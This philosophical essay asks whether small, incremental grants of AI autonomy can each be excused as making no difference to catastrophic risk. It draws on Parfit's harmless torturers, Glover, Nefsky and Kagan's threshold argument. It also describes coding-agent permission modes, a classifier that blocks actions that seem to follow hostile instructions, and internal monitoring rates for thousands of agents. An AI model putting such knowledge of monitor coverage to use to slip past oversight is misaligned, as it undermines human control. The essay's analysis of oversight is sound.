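# Whether any single small step of AI autonomy can make a difference to catastrophe

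## What a small grant of autonomy is, and what it means to make no difference

AI developers decide how much their systems may do without a person's approval. A coding assistant that once stopped before every command now works alone for most of an hour. A system that could only read files gets permission to change them, and later to use the internet. Most of these decisions are small, and a developer can defend almost any of them by saying it doesn't change the risk of catastrophe. Catastrophe here means an outcome on the scale of mass death or lasting loss of human control over AI systems.

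That defence is a no-difference argument, meaning an argument that an act is permissible because the outcome would be no worse with it than without it, even though many such acts together do great harm. Philosophers have disputed such arguments at least since Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984), which describes torturers who each add too little pain for a victim to notice. *Inefficacy, Pre-emption and Structural Injustice* (Venkatesh 2023) lists the everyday examples of voting, carbon emissions and eating meat, where large numbers of people plainly change the outcome but no single person seems to.

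### How developers widen autonomy

An autonomy grant is one decision that lets an AI system do more without human approval, such as a new permission, a longer unattended run or less review. Anthropic's *Permission modes* describes a series of such grants in Claude Code, a tool in which the company's Claude models write and run software. In manual mode, the tool stops for approval before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network. In the next, more permissive setting, it edits, moves and deletes files in the working folder without stopping. In auto mode, a second AI model, the classifier, reviews actions in the user's place and blocks those that go beyond the request or appear to follow hostile instructions. The most permissive setting removes nearly all the checks.

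A user who switches to auto mode grants autonomy for one session or one machine. A developer that changes the default grants it for everyone who never touches the setting, and Anthropic has done this in stages. In March 2026, when Anthropic published *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026), manual approval was still the default. The company had announced auto mode in *Auto mode for Claude Code* as a research preview on its Team plan, with business and programming customers to follow within days. In August, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced the change for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans. Newer versions of the tool start interactive sessions in auto mode on every plan, and on October 22 Anthropic announced the same default for most Claude apps on Pro, Max and Team. Anyone who objected to the October step would have had to explain what set it apart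 from the earlier ones. Whether a grant counts as small also depends on how the developer divides it, since several small grants can add up to the same total as one large one.

Grants arrive in batches, too. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Code, Codex and Agentic Coding #7*, covered auto mode in the same round-up as a redesign for running several agents in parallel, wider control of the user's computer and automatic repair of failed software checks. (An agent is an AI system with tools that let it act, for example by running code or sending messages.)

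Internet access and credentials follow the same pattern. Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, runs commands without network access unless the user turns it on. Its cloud version removes secrets, such as passwords and access keys, before the agent starts work. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* also describes a setting that sends approval requests to a reviewer agent instead of the user. A developer that reversed any of these defaults would be granting autonomy.

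A developer also grants autonomy when it runs more agents with the same number of people watching. In September 2026 Anthropic published figures on its own operations in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. About 30,000 agents were at work at any one time in August on the company's most-used internal platform, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. At that scale, a permission that looks trivial for one agent goes to thousands. An automated monitor checked every action before it ran, making more than a billion decisions over the month, and blocked about one in 47,000. A second automated system flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 cases a week reached a person.

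Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) gives figures for customers' use of Claude. The median turn, measured from when Claude starts work to when it stops, lasted about 45 seconds. The length exceeded by only one turn in a thousand rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026, then fell somewhat. New users let Claude run without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. The experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, so they had not stopped watching.

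The longest turns grew smoothly across model releases, which complicates any count of grants. Anthropic treats autonomy as a characteristic of a deployment, shaped jointly by the model, the user and the product's design. The autonomy a system exercises can therefore grow even when its developer decides nothing, and a developer that counts only its own decisions will miss some of that growth.

### The argument

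Set out in steps, the no-difference argument for a grant runs as follows.

1. This grant is small.
2. The risk of catastrophe is therefore the same with the grant as without it.
3. The grant therefore needs no justification as a risk.

This argument is a reconstruction, and Anthropic defended its August change on other grounds. The company reported that users approved 97% of permission prompts, many of them apparently by reflex. In a trial with 1,053 paid testers, people stopped 13.6% of the dangerous commands planted among the prompts, while the classifier stopped 89%. Anthropic was thus claiming that the grant lowers risk, which further testing could support or refute. The no-difference argument takes far less work to make, because the grant's small size seems to settle the matter. A developer could also use it any number of times, since the hundredth grant would still be small.

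Most of the problems are in Step 2, because people use "makes no difference" for quite separate claims. In the strict sense, an act makes no difference if the outcome is the same with or without it, whatever else happens. This can be true because the act has no path to the outcome, as might be the case with permission to rename files on an isolated machine that holds nothing of value. It can also be true because the outcome is already settled. The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell, in *When is inefficacy objectionable* (2020), imagines that everyone else is certain to bring about a collective harm no matter what he does, and concludes that he has no reason to make a futile gesture of cooperation. Few would disagree. But a developer who relies on this sense has to know that its grant could not contribute to catastrophe under any circumstances, and the grant's small size does not establish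 that.

More often people mean that the change is too small to count. This can mean two things, which Chappell distinguishes in *Nefsky on Tiny Chances and Tiny Differences* (2020), a response to a survey by the philosopher Julia Nefsky. A voter has a tiny chance of making a large difference, while someone who adds a pint of water to a cart that will serve ten thousand thirsty men gives each man about one extra drop, which is a tiny difference at best. Whether a drop can matter to a thirsty man is a hard question about perception and pain. An autonomy grant looks more like the vote, because the catastrophe at issue is enormous and only the chance of affecting it can be tiny. In *The Problem of Collective Impact*, Nefsky distinguishes a minuscule chance from no chance, though she thinks a minuscule chance can amount to none for practical purposes. Comparing a change with the whole problem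 is also misleading. Venkatesh observes that helping one poor child get an education barely reduces global poverty but may still transform the child's life.

Some acts are also said to make no difference because someone else would do them anyway. Philosophers call this pre-emption, where an act causes a harm that another person would otherwise have caused. Venkatesh illustrates it with Bernard Williams's story of George, a chemist who can take a job in chemical weapons research or leave it to another scientist who will do equivalent work. George's research may have large effects, and his taking the job makes no difference only because the other scientist would do the work if he refused. A developer who says that a competitor would ship the same feature is using the same reasoning. It would excuse a huge grant of autonomy as readily as a small one, so it cannot support the move from step 1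 to step 2.

### Expected harm, and three meanings of "negligible"

The usual way to judge whether a chance of harm is too small to count is to calculate the expected harm, which is the sum of each possible harm's size multiplied by its probability. Venkatesh uses the example of a gun with only some of its chambers loaded. Firing it at a person is wrong even though it will probably do nothing. If the gun has six chambers, one bullet and a shot that is certain to kill, the expected harm of pulling the trigger is one sixth of a death. This figure is an average over many such trigger-pulls, and it allows comparison between risks that differ in both size and likelihood.

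Rare events can account for most of the expected harm. Suppose a new permission carries a 1 in 100 chance of destroying one day's work and a 1 in 10,000 chance of destroying 500 days' work. The expected loss is 0.01 days from the more common accident and 0.05 days from the rare one, so five sixths of it comes from an event that a developer could easily never see in testing. The harm a grant adds is the expected harm with it minus the expected harm without it, which can be negative if the grant replaces a careless human check with a better automatic one.

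"Negligible" is as ambiguous as "no difference". It can mean zero, below a tolerance that someone has decided in advance to accept, or small compared with the benefit. Only zero supports the developer's step 2 as written. A risk below the tolerance is still a risk, and it is acceptable only if the tolerance is, so we need to know who set the tolerance and whether it applies to one grant or to the whole series. Judging a risk to be small compared with the benefit is the kind of justification that the developer, in step 3, claims is unnecessary.

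All three meanings have some counterpart in Anthropic's August announcement. The company wrote that auto mode "does not eliminate risk", which rules out zero. It tested whether the mode was at least as safe as an average user clicking through prompts. This test concerns marginal risk, the risk that a system or decision adds to a stated baseline, and the baseline serves as a kind of tolerance. The company also reported a benefit: business customers using auto mode shipped about 25% more pull requests (packages of proposed code changes), although people who choose the mode may differ from those who do not. None of this measures catastrophic risk. The highest score on the scale Anthropic used to grade real sessions stood for irreversible harm across one company, such as a leak of all its source code, so a grant can do well on that scale while its effect on far larger harms stays unknown.

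### One hundred grants

Suppose a developer makes 100 grants of autonomy, one after another. The probability of a catastrophe that kills 10 million people is 0.1% before the first grant and 1.1% after the last, over the same length of time. Everything else stays fixed, so the grants account for the whole rise. These numbers are made up for illustration.

The cumulative risk, the total that the series adds from its fixed starting point, is one percentage point. This total does not determine how much each grant adds. Each might add the same amount, or one might add all of it and the other ninety-nine nothing. Some might even reduce the risk while others increase it by more. The developer at grant 37 cannot tell which of these is true by looking at that grant, because it sees only a modest new permission and a set of tests that the system has passed.

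In the philosophers' cases, the many acts usually belong to many people, each of whom typically acts once and cannot control the others. Here a single developer made all 100 grants. Super (2024), in *Collective Doings in Progress and the Attribution Problem*, notes that the puzzle arises within one agent's series of acts as well as across a group. A single agent has fewer excuses, because the developer can look up its earlier grants, set a limit before the series starts, and stop without anyone else's cooperation. Nefsky, writing about people who drive and fly, argues that the obligation is to refrain enough of the time, so that only a person's choices over time show whether she has met it. This applies fairly well to a company, which has records of its past choices. In practice, though, different teams may approve different grants, and it is possible that nobody is responsible for adding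 them up.

Competition between companies brings back the problem of many separate actors. Anthropic and OpenAI sell competing tools with similar levels of permission, and each can treat the other's next grant as a market condition outside its control. Chappell describes an "each/we dilemma", in which each party acts rightly by the theory it follows but the parties together produce a bad result. If five companies each made 20 of the 100 grants, any one of them could halt its own 20, but it would still face the risk from the other 80, and its rivals might make the grants it had declined.

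## Parfit's harmless torturers and responsibility as part of a group

In his 1975 paper *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It*, the philosopher Jonathan Glover criticized several excuses for acting badly. A scientist might take a job in weapons research because somebody else would take it anyway, or a person might give nothing to famine relief because the gift would be too small to matter. Glover thought the second excuse was often mistaken, because feeding one person matters just as much when millions of others are hungry. But sometimes the harm one person does really is tiny, and for those cases he distinguished two kinds of threshold.

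An absolute threshold is a sharp line between two outcomes. A candidate whose rival has 1,000 votes loses with 999 and wins with 1,001, and a vote that leaves the total on the same side of the line doesn't change who wins. A discrimination threshold is a limit on what people can notice. Someone who runs a heater during an electricity shortage may lengthen the community's power cut by a hundredth of a second. Nobody can notice the difference, but each heater makes the cut longer.

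Glover held that if it takes a hundred acts like mine to produce a noticeable harm, I have caused a hundredth of that harm, even if no one can notice the effect of my act alone. He called this the principle of divisibility and defended it with a story. A hundred armed bandits raid a village where a hundred people are eating lunch, and each bandit takes one villager's plate. A week later they return, but they now have moral qualms. Each plate holds a hundred beans, so each bandit takes one bean from every plate. No villager can notice the loss of a single bean, so every bandit can claim to have harmed no one, but the villagers go as hungry as before.

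The story makes it hard to count the harm of taking one bean as zero, but it gives less support for counting it as a hundredth. Spiekermann (2014), in *Small Impacts and Imperceptible Effects*, calls the argument weak because it only points to the unpalatable results of rejecting the principle. Glover himself hesitated over the case of someone who is the only person in the country to ignore an appeal to save power. He was inclined to give that person's use no weight because it never combines with anyone else's to make a noticeable difference. He accepted that, as a result, how harmful an act is can depend on what other people do.

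### Parfit's torturers

Parfit's cases, in chapter 3 of *Reasons and Persons*, have the same structure as the two raids. In the first, the Bad Old Days, a thousand torturers have one victim each. Every victim starts the day in mild pain. Each torturer turns the switch on his victim's machine a thousand times. No single turn makes a difference the victim can notice, but by the end the victim is in severe pain. In the second case, each torturer instead presses a button that turns the switch once on all thousand machines. Each switch is still turned a thousand times, so every victim suffers as much as before. But no torturer has made anybody's pain noticeably worse, so Parfit calls them the Harmless Torturers.

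Hardly anyone would excuse a torturer in the Bad Old Days because his victim could not feel any single turn of the switch. The excuse seems more plausible when the torturers divide the turns among themselves, even though this makes no difference to the victims. Parfit thought that the Harmless Torturers act just as wrongly as they did before, and that people who doubt this add up the effects of actions incorrectly.

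### Five mistakes in moral mathematics

Parfit lists five such errors. One is crediting each member of a group with an equal share of what the group achieves. Suppose four people can save a hundred trapped miners by standing on a platform, and I could either be the fourth or go elsewhere and save ten other people alone. An equal share would credit me with saving twenty-five miners, which seems better than saving ten people. But a fifth person is ready to take my place, so 110 people live if I go elsewhere and only a hundred if I stay. Glover's hundredths also come from dividing a total equally, so they are reliable only where each contribution adds the same amount. Dividing the risk of a series of autonomy grants equally among them has the same problem.

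The second mistake is to look only at the effects of the particular act. In Spiekermann's example, two snipers shoot a man through the heart at the same instant, when either bullet alone would have killed him. Neither sniper made a difference to whether he died, so if only the effects of each act matter, neither did wrong. Parfit found this verdict absurd and concluded that an act that harms nobody can still be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people. Some philosophers accept the verdict, including Frank Jackson, who argues that people who judge acts by their consequences should say that neither shot was wrong, at least when each sniper was certain to fire regardless of the other.

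The third mistake, ignoring small chances, matters most for catastrophic risk. Parfit's example is voting. If one vote has a one in a hundred million chance of deciding an American election, and the result affects two hundred million people, the expected benefit of voting for the better candidate is twice the average benefit per person. For someone who cares equally about everyone, voting is worthwhile if that average is more than half the burden of voting.

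Parfit's *Correspondence* (1981) answers the objection that it is irrational to think about chances this small, and he used the same answer again in the book. He grants that we may reasonably ignore a one-in-a-million risk of causing a single death. But most of us don't think a nuclear engineer should ignore the same chance of killing a million people. The expected harm is a millionth of a death in the first case and one death in the second.

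In the book, Parfit extends the example to a reactor with many components, each of which has a one-in-a-million chance on any given day of failing in a way that causes a catastrophe. An engineer who ignored every chance of that size would ignore all of the components. With a hundred reactors of a thousand such components each, the risk would arise 100,000 times a day, and we should expect a catastrophe about every ten days. So a small chance deserves attention when the stakes are very high or when people take it very many times. An autonomy grant can meet both conditions, because one permission may apply to thousands of agents that run every day. In the made-up series of 100 grants that adds one percentage point to the probability of catastrophe, the average grant adds one chance in 10,000, which is a hundred times the chance that Parfit thought an engineer must consider.

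The fourth mistake is to ignore trivial effects on large numbers of people. A commuter who drives instead of taking the bus may save some time but delay a thousand others by two seconds each, which adds up to more than half an hour. If all commuters ignore these small delays, they all sit in traffic every day. Parfit's fishermen make the same mistake. Each takes a larger catch, which does trivial harm to each of the others, and after a few seasons they cannot feed their families.

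The fifth mistake is to think that imperceptible effects cannot make an act wrong. Parfit argues against this with a thousand thirsty, wounded men who share equally whatever water a cart brings them. If the cart holds a hundred pints, each man gets a tenth of a pint. One more pint gives each man an extra thousandth of a pint, which is too little for him to notice. If pain cannot lessen without the sufferer noticing, his pain must be at least as bad as it was before. The same holds for every further pint up to a thousand. "At least as bad as" seems to be transitive, so if A is at least as bad as B, and B is at least as bad as C, then A is at least as bad as C. The nine hundred comparisons therefore imply that a man who drinks a whole pint suffers at least as much as he would with a tenth of one.

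That is absurd, so at least one of the assumptions behind it must be false. Parfit kept transitivity and accepted that pain can get slightly better or worse without the sufferer noticing. He says that people make small mistakes about their own experiences in many other cases, and that a man's desire for his pain to stop may weaken slightly without his being able to tell. Shelly Kagan denies that pain can change imperceptibly, and Nefsky has criticised his argument.

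### Whether each torturer does harm

If pain can change unnoticeably, each Harmless Torturer acts wrongly because he makes a thousand people suffer slightly more, and the slight increases add up to as much suffering as he used to inflict on one person. For readers who don't believe pain can change unnoticeably, Parfit's alternative is that each torturer acts wrongly as a member of a group whose acts together cause great suffering.

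The case of a lone torturer separates the two explanations. Only one torturer turns up for work, and natural causes have already put every victim in about as much pain as five hundred turns of the switch would. He presses his button. He belongs to no group, so if he acts wrongly, it must be because of what he himself does. Parfit believed that he does act wrongly. But according to *Defence Against Parfit's Torturers* (McMahan 2021), Parfit recommended in the first printing of the book that we appeal to what groups do, because that was less controversial. In a later printing, he questioned whether it could matter that a person's bad effects combine with other people's rather than with nature's.

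McMahan shares the doubt about groups but thinks that adding up each torturer's harm also gives the wrong answer. He imagines a thousand Inflictors who each give a barely noticeable shock to a thousand people, with no shared victims, so that a million people each feel one trivial pain. Each Inflictor causes as much total pain as a Harmless Torturer whose shocks are equally slight, yet what the Inflictors do is plainly less bad. McMahan explains the difference by saying that a Harmless Torturer knowingly adds to agony and an Inflictor does not. A defender of Parfit could reply that a shock counts for more when the victim is already in agony, but that nearly concedes McMahan's point. A grant of autonomy that delays a million users by a few seconds each is like the work of an Inflictor. A grant that slightly raises the risk of mass death contributes to something far worse, even if the total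 expected harm is the same.

Shrader-Frechette (1987), in *Parfit and Mistakes in Moral Mathematics*, agreed with Parfit that unnoticed effects on large numbers of people can make acts wrong, but she objected to his reliance on unnoticed pain. If people can be mistaken about their own pain, she argued, we have no reliable way to check that comparisons of pain are transitive, and transitivity was his reason for accepting unnoticeable pain. Pain is also a poor model of harm, because a person who breathes in a pesticide may feel nothing and still suffer cell damage. Her main complaint was that Parfit sorted acts into those that harm and those that don't, and left out acts that raise the probability of harm.

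Her alternative is that a jolt nobody feels can still harm the victim by bringing him closer to the point where a further jolt will hurt. Risk assessors already reason this way. She cites an estimate that one rad of radiation causes about 0.0002 cancers per person, so if 5,000 people each receive that dose, we should expect one extra cancer, even though none of them can feel the exposure and no doctor could say whose cancer it caused.

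Parfit responded that anyone who denies unnoticeable pain has to give up transitivity. Shrader-Frechette answered that transitivity is only in doubt for a few words like "painful" and "red", which have no measurable standard, and that physical measures of harm don't have this problem. The last torturer, who presses his button after 999 others have finished, is a harder case for her because he brings the victim closer to a point that nobody is going to push the victim past. She could still count the microscopic physical change as a harm, but then she has to answer Spiekermann's objection to such views and explain why a change is wrong if no one experiences any consequence of it.

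Her account of individual harm applies more easily to autonomy grants than the others do. A grant can raise the probability of a catastrophe without anyone feeling the increase, and by less than any safety test would detect. But developers have nothing like the radiation estimate, which rests on studies of people exposed to measured doses, so a developer may accept that its grant could add risk and still have little idea how much.

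### Harming as a member of a group

Parfit's group explanation avoids the puzzle about pain, but it needs a way to decide who belongs to the group. His principle for the torturers covers people who would cause suffering if enough of them acted, would cause the most if all of them acted, and know this while believing that enough others will act. But if one torturer fewer would make no difference, 999 torturers cause as much suffering as 1,000, so the second condition is not met. Nefsky, in *Fairness, Participation and the Real Problem of Collective Harm*, argues similarly that a torturer whose turn of the dial makes no difference can deny that the turn is among the acts that cause the harm. She notes that Parfit conceded in 1986 that his principles for group membership excluded the very acts he wanted to include.

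Being part of a group also gives people a way to avoid blame. Shrader-Frechette observed that companies and governments often claim that the other acts needed to produce a harm have not happened or are unlikely to happen. Her example is the roughly 400,000 American servicemen exposed to fallout from nuclear tests between 1951 and 1962. Thousands of them or their survivors blamed the tests for injuries and deaths, but courts had awarded benefits to only ten men, because it was hard to prove that all the exposures needed to cause the damage had occurred.

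Christopher Kutz holds that people act as a group when each intends to do a part in a shared project, and that each is then accountable for what the project causes. Nefsky retells his example of two friends on a picnic, in which one fetches the drinks while the other ruins a flower bed by spreading the blanket over it. The friend who fetched the drinks may still owe the gardener an apology. But he did nothing wrong, so being accountable in this sense does not show that someone acted wrongly. The view also does not cover people who drive or buy cheap clothes, since they have no shared project.

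Nefsky (2023), in *Participation, Collective Impact, and Your Instrumental Significance*, adds a more general objection. Someone with a pint of water asks why she should pour it into the cart if it won't help. Telling her that she would be doing her part doesn't answer her question, because she doubts that adding a useless pint is part of relieving thirst. If doing her part only means expressing solidarity, she could hold up a banner instead of giving up her water.

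Jan Willem Wieland and Rutger van Oeveren tried to define participation without requiring intention. On their account, a person participates by adding to whatever causes the outcome once enough people add to it, such as water in the cart or greenhouse gas in the atmosphere. In Nefsky's counterexample, two starving hikers need food from a vending machine that sells granola bars at four dollars each and gives no change. Three passers-by have five dollars, ten dollars and a quarter respectively. The two notes buy three bars, and adding the quarter brings the total to $15.25, which still buys three. The quarter adds to the total but helps no one, so it is hard to see why anyone would be morally required to give it. By the same reasoning, a permission can add to a system's autonomy without adding to the danger, as with permission to rename files on an isolated machine.

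### Helping without making a difference

Nefsky concludes that a person's reason to act must depend on what the act can do for the outcome, but she denies that the act must make a difference by itself. She had developed this idea in her 2017 paper *How You Can Help, Without Making a Difference*. On her account, an act that could be part of what causes an outcome can help bring it about if, when the person acts, it is still possible that the outcome will fail to come about at least partly because too few people act this way, and also still possible that it will come about at least partly because enough people do.

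A pint of water can help the men while their relief is still in doubt, even if no single pint determines how they feel. Putting coins in a parking meter when parking is free cannot help to avoid a fine, since a lack of coins could never lead to one. Baling out a sinking ship with buckets cannot help either if infallible pumps are about to start. A developer can help to prevent a catastrophe by withholding a grant of autonomy if the outcome is still open and might depend partly on how many grants the developer withholds.

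Fanciullo, in *What Is the Point of Helping?*, argues that these conditions are too broad. He imagines replacing the other people with one machine that will add either 9,999 pints or none. The men's relief is in doubt and may fail for lack of water, yet adding one pint looks pointless when everything depends on the machine. A defender could answer that machines don't act, so relief could not fail for lack of other people's acts. Fanciullo then imagines 9,999 machines with one pint each, every one as likely to contribute as the person it replaces. It would be strange if this change removed the reason to add a pint. He also imagines people who don't intend to give their water but may slip on a wet floor and spill it into the cart. These spills might count as acts, although the case seems close to the one with machines. Requiring the acts to be intentional would rule out the spills but wouldn't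 explain why other people's intentions matter.

A defender of Nefsky could reply more simply by dropping the requirement that the other contributions be acts, and accepting that one should add a pint alongside the 9,999 machines. This reply doesn't settle the harder case of the single machine. That case has a parallel in AI if catastrophe depends on one large decision, such as whether to give a system control of weapons, and small grants of autonomy elsewhere play no part in it. A developer would need evidence that the danger works this way before treating its small grants as pointless.

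Andrea Asker raises a different objection in *The problem of collective impact: why helping doesn't do the trick* (2023). Nefsky holds that the strength of a reason to help depends on how serious the outcome is, how much the act could contribute, and how open the outcome is, with reasons strongest when the chances are near even. Asker points out that in large real cases the contribution may be tiny and other causes, such as legislation, may decide the result. The reason to help is then easily outweighed, which is the fault Nefsky found in appeals to expected benefit. Nefsky could reply that the reason is strong by default, because each act makes progress towards the outcome whether or not it decides the outcome. Asker answers that people who appeal to small chances could claim the same default strength for their reasons.

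This objection has some force when applied to AI autonomy. If the chance of catastrophe is 1%, the outcome is far from evenly balanced, and no one knows how much one grant of autonomy contributes. Only the severity of the harm clearly counts towards a strong reason. The developer ends up weighing severity against likelihood and contribution, which looks much like estimating expected harm.

Spiekermann accepts that no torturer makes a difference alone, but still tries to explain the wrong in terms of expected harm. Suppose a victim never feels one extra turn of the switch but always feels two. Each torturer then belongs to many pairs whose joint action the victim would feel. Spiekermann calls the smallest groups of this kind minimal perceptible subsets. A torturer adds to expected harm if there is some chance that everyone else in such a group will turn the switch and some chance that none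 of them will. He acts wrongly because he ignores the risk that his act will combine with acts others have not yet decided on.

Once 999 torturers have pressed, nothing is left undecided, and Spiekermann accepts that the last one may press too. McMahan and Parfit would disagree. Spiekermann's conditions would also excuse all thousand torturers if everyone were certain that all the others would press, because no group's choices would then be in doubt. He could fairly respond that free choices are seldom certain in advance, and he offers the view only as a sketch. Still, it seems wrong that a perfectly reliable team of torturers should have a better excuse than an unreliable one. Nefsky's account has a similar gap once the outcome is inevitable. She feels there is some reason not to turn the dial even then, but treats the reason against taking part in an inevitable harm as a separate problem.

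### One developer pressing every button

Most of these difficulties come from dividing the harmful acts among different people. A developer that makes all 100 grants resembles a torturer in the Bad Old Days, who turns the switch a thousand times on one victim. Spiekermann makes a similar point about carbon emissions. A short Sunday drive may do no noticeable harm, but we can treat a person's driving over a year as one larger act and judge its effects directly. He set repeated acts by one agent aside as the easier case and turned to torturers who press only once. A developer's grants are the easier case, so it can judge the whole series without settling whether any single grant makes a difference.

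The developer also has less claim to treat its other grants as fixed than a torturer, who cannot unpress his colleagues' buttons. The developer decides its own future grants, and it can often reverse past ones by restoring an approval prompt or cutting off network access. At grant 37, then, it cannot excuse the new permission by saying that the other 99 will happen anyway. Grants can also influence each other. Glover describes spirals in which each vote for a small party encourages further votes. Similarly, a permission that has caused no trouble for a month may make the next one easier to approve, and the same people may be approving both.

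If a hundred teams in a large company approve one grant each, every team is in the position of a Harmless Torturer and can say that its own grant hardly matters, but the company has still made all hundred grants. The teams also intend to contribute to a shared product, so Kutz's account fits them much better than it fits drivers. They share responsibility for the product's unintended damage, roughly as both friends do for the flower bed. It doesn't follow that any one team is at fault, but someone in the company can add up the grants, which no one could easily do for a million drivers.

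The comparison with torture is limited because the torturers know that their acts together cause agony and do no good, whereas a developer may reasonably believe that its whole series of grants of autonomy adds very little risk and brings large benefits. If that belief is well founded, the group explanation gives no reason to stop. But the developer needs grounds for that belief about the whole series, and the small size of each grant does not provide them.

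The excuse of being one among many is stronger between companies. Rival developers have no shared project in Kutz's sense, and none of them can cancel the others' grants of autonomy. On McMahan's view, though, it makes no moral difference whether the danger a developer adds to comes from partners, rivals or nature. On Nefsky's account, each company has a reason to hold back as long as the outcome is open and restraint by enough of them could affect it. A company deciding on its own grants therefore has to count the risk from its rivals' grants as part of the danger it is adding to.

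## Kagan's argument from unknown thresholds

Parfit's torturers are a particular problem for consequentialists, who judge an act only by whether things would have gone better without it. If the victims would have suffered just as much had one torturer stayed at home, a consequentialist seems to have no objection to what he did. In *Do I Make a Difference?* (2011), the philosopher Shelly Kagan argues that consequentialists can condemn such acts individually, without appealing to what groups do or to each person's share of the total. In his view, a person's share of the harm doesn't show what his own act brings about, because he can belong to a group that does great harm while his act has no effect.

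### Two kinds of case

Kagan thinks two mechanisms can make single acts look harmless. In an imperceptible-difference case, every act changes something, such as the current in a torture machine, but by too little for anyone to notice. In a triggering case, most acts change nothing that matters, but reaching some number of acts brings about a large harm. Hedden describes triggering cases more exactly in *Consequentialism and Collective Action*, as cases with one or more numbers *k* such that the outcome is worse if at least *k* people act than if fewer do.

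Kagan's example of a triggering case is a village that lives off a small lake. The fish replace themselves each year if every villager keeps to a fixed catch, but if several dozen villagers each take one extra fish, the population crashes and everyone suffers. The stock recovers fully up to some unknown number of extra fish and collapses beyond it, rather than the crash getting slightly worse with each one. Richard Chappell had earlier called such effects "chunky impacts", as he recalls in *Consequentialism and Individual Impact* (2011).

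A villager who takes an extra fish will almost certainly make no difference, but she cannot rule out that taking it will bring about the whole collapse. Kagan treats this as an ordinary decision under uncertainty, in which she should multiply the harm by its probability. By the same method, the expected harm is zero in an imperceptible-difference case, where no act has any chance of making a difference that matters. Kagan spends much of his paper arguing that such cases cannot exist.

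### Twenty-five chickens

Kagan applies the method to a shopper buying chicken from a butcher. He assumes that a factory-farmed chicken suffers more than a diner gains by eating it instead of a vegetarian meal. If the butcher ordered one more bird from the farm after every sale, each purchase would do more harm than good. But real butchers order chickens by the crate. Each time the butcher has sold, say, 25 chickens, he orders another crate of 25, and the farm raises and kills 25 more. Whether he has sold 7, 13 or 23 chickens makes no difference to the order.

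Kagan imagines a light over the counter. It is green most of the time, turns yellow when the butcher has sold 24 chickens, and flashes red at the 25th sale. A shopper who saw green could buy without affecting any bird, and a shopper who saw yellow would know that her purchase would cause 25 birds to suffer. Without the light, a shopper has a 1 in 25 chance of triggering an order for 25 chickens and a 24 in 25 chance of changing nothing. The expected harm is 1/25 × 25 = 1 bird's suffering, the same as if the butcher ordered one chicken from the farm after every sale.

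The shopper can work out her expected harm without knowing the size of the crate. If the butcher orders *T* birds after every *T* sales, the shopper has a 1 in *T* chance of affecting *T* birds, so the expected harm is still one bird. If the farm adjusts its flock only by a thousand at a time, her chance of making a difference falls to 1 in 1,000, but the possible harm rises to 1,000 birds.

### Why the size of the group matters

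Kagan then corrects this account, because a shopper's place in the queue does not matter. Suppose exactly 25 people buy a chicken today. The 25th buyer triggers the order, but if any of the other 24 had stayed at home, the butcher would have sold only 24 chickens and ordered nothing. Each of the 25 buyers could therefore have spared 25 birds by not buying one.

Now suppose 67 people buy. The butcher orders two crates, and he would also have ordered two for 66 buyers, so none of the 67 made a difference. This includes the 50th buyer, who saw the light turn red. If she had walked past, the next person in the queue would have triggered the same order, because the order depends on how many people buy that day.

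| Buyers that day | Crates ordered | Crates with one buyer fewer | Birds spared if any one buyer had stayed away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 1 | 0 | 25 |
| 67 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 75 | 3 | 2 | 25 |
| 150 | 6 | 5 | 25 |

A shopper usually has no idea how many people will buy. If she has no reason to think one total more likely than another, there is a 1 in 25 chance that the total, including her, will be a multiple of 25. The expected harm of her purchase is therefore still one bird.

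The difference one buyer makes is not a share of the total order. On the day with 150 buyers, each made a difference of 25 birds. These differences add up to 3,750 birds, although the butcher ordered only 150. On the day with 67 buyers, the differences add up to zero, although he ordered 50. One bird per buyer is correct only as an average over all the totals the buyer thinks possible.

### The general formula

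Let *n* people act, and let exactly one of the *n* acts trigger the harm. Write *B* for the size of the total harm and *g* for the total benefit, with both as positive numbers. Each act brings a benefit of *g/n* whatever happens. With probability 1/*n* it also triggers the harm, so its expected value is

(1/*n*)(*g/n* − *B*) + ((*n* − 1)/*n*)(*g/n*).

The two benefit terms add up to *g/n*, because the act brings the benefit whether or not it triggers the harm. Subtracting the expected harm, *B/n*, gives each act an expected value of *g/n* − *B/n*, which is negative whenever *B* is greater than *g*.

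Kagan writes the result with a plus sign, as *g/n* + *B/n*, which is correct only if the harm is a negative number. Dasinger's German reconstruction of the argument, *Können Konsequenzialisten mit Überdeterminiertheit umgehen?* (2016), treats the harm as negative. It uses made-up values of 25 for the pleasure of eating a crate of chickens and −500 for the suffering caused by producing them, so each purchase has an expected value of 1 − 20 = −19.

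Dasinger also objects that the formula gives the value of buying a chicken without comparing it to any alternative. But Kagan defines *B* and *g* as additional harm and benefit, so the formula already includes the comparison if we take *g* to be what buyers gain over their next best meal. Dasinger's objection to dividing the benefits equally is better, because some people enjoy chicken more than others, and a buyer should compare her own benefit with *B/n*.

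An act's expected harm is the same if the total harm is divided among several thresholds. With five thresholds that each bring a fifth of the harm, an act is five times as likely to cross one, but crossing it does a fifth as much harm.

The expected harm, *B/n*, looks like the equal share that Kagan rejected, and Glover would have reached the same number by dividing the total. But the expected harm can change when a buyer learns more about her situation. Kagan imagines a phone call that proves to a shopper that the butcher orders at multiples of 25 and that exactly 66 other people will buy chickens today. Her purchase would make the total 67, so its expected harm is now zero, and she may as well buy the chicken unless her example encourages others. Kagan accepts this, though he expects some readers to find it disappointing. An equal share of the harm would have stayed the same after the call.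 If the callers had instead told her that 74 others would buy, the expected harm of her purchase would have risen from one bird to 25.

### What the argument assumes

The argument assumes that the person acting is unsure where the threshold lies, how many others will act, or both. The phone call removes that assumption. As Hedden observes, more evidence about either will usually lower the expected harm of an act, because most acts are nowhere near a threshold. In the rare case where an act is right at the threshold, more evidence raises the expected harm.

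To get from ignorance to a probability of 1/*n*, Kagan assumes that, without special information, every position relative to the threshold is equally likely. This is plausible for a shopper who has never thought about the butcher's stock, but less so for someone who knows roughly how the system works. The philosopher Mark Budolfson objects that buyers know of buffers in the supply chain that keep most purchases far from any threshold.

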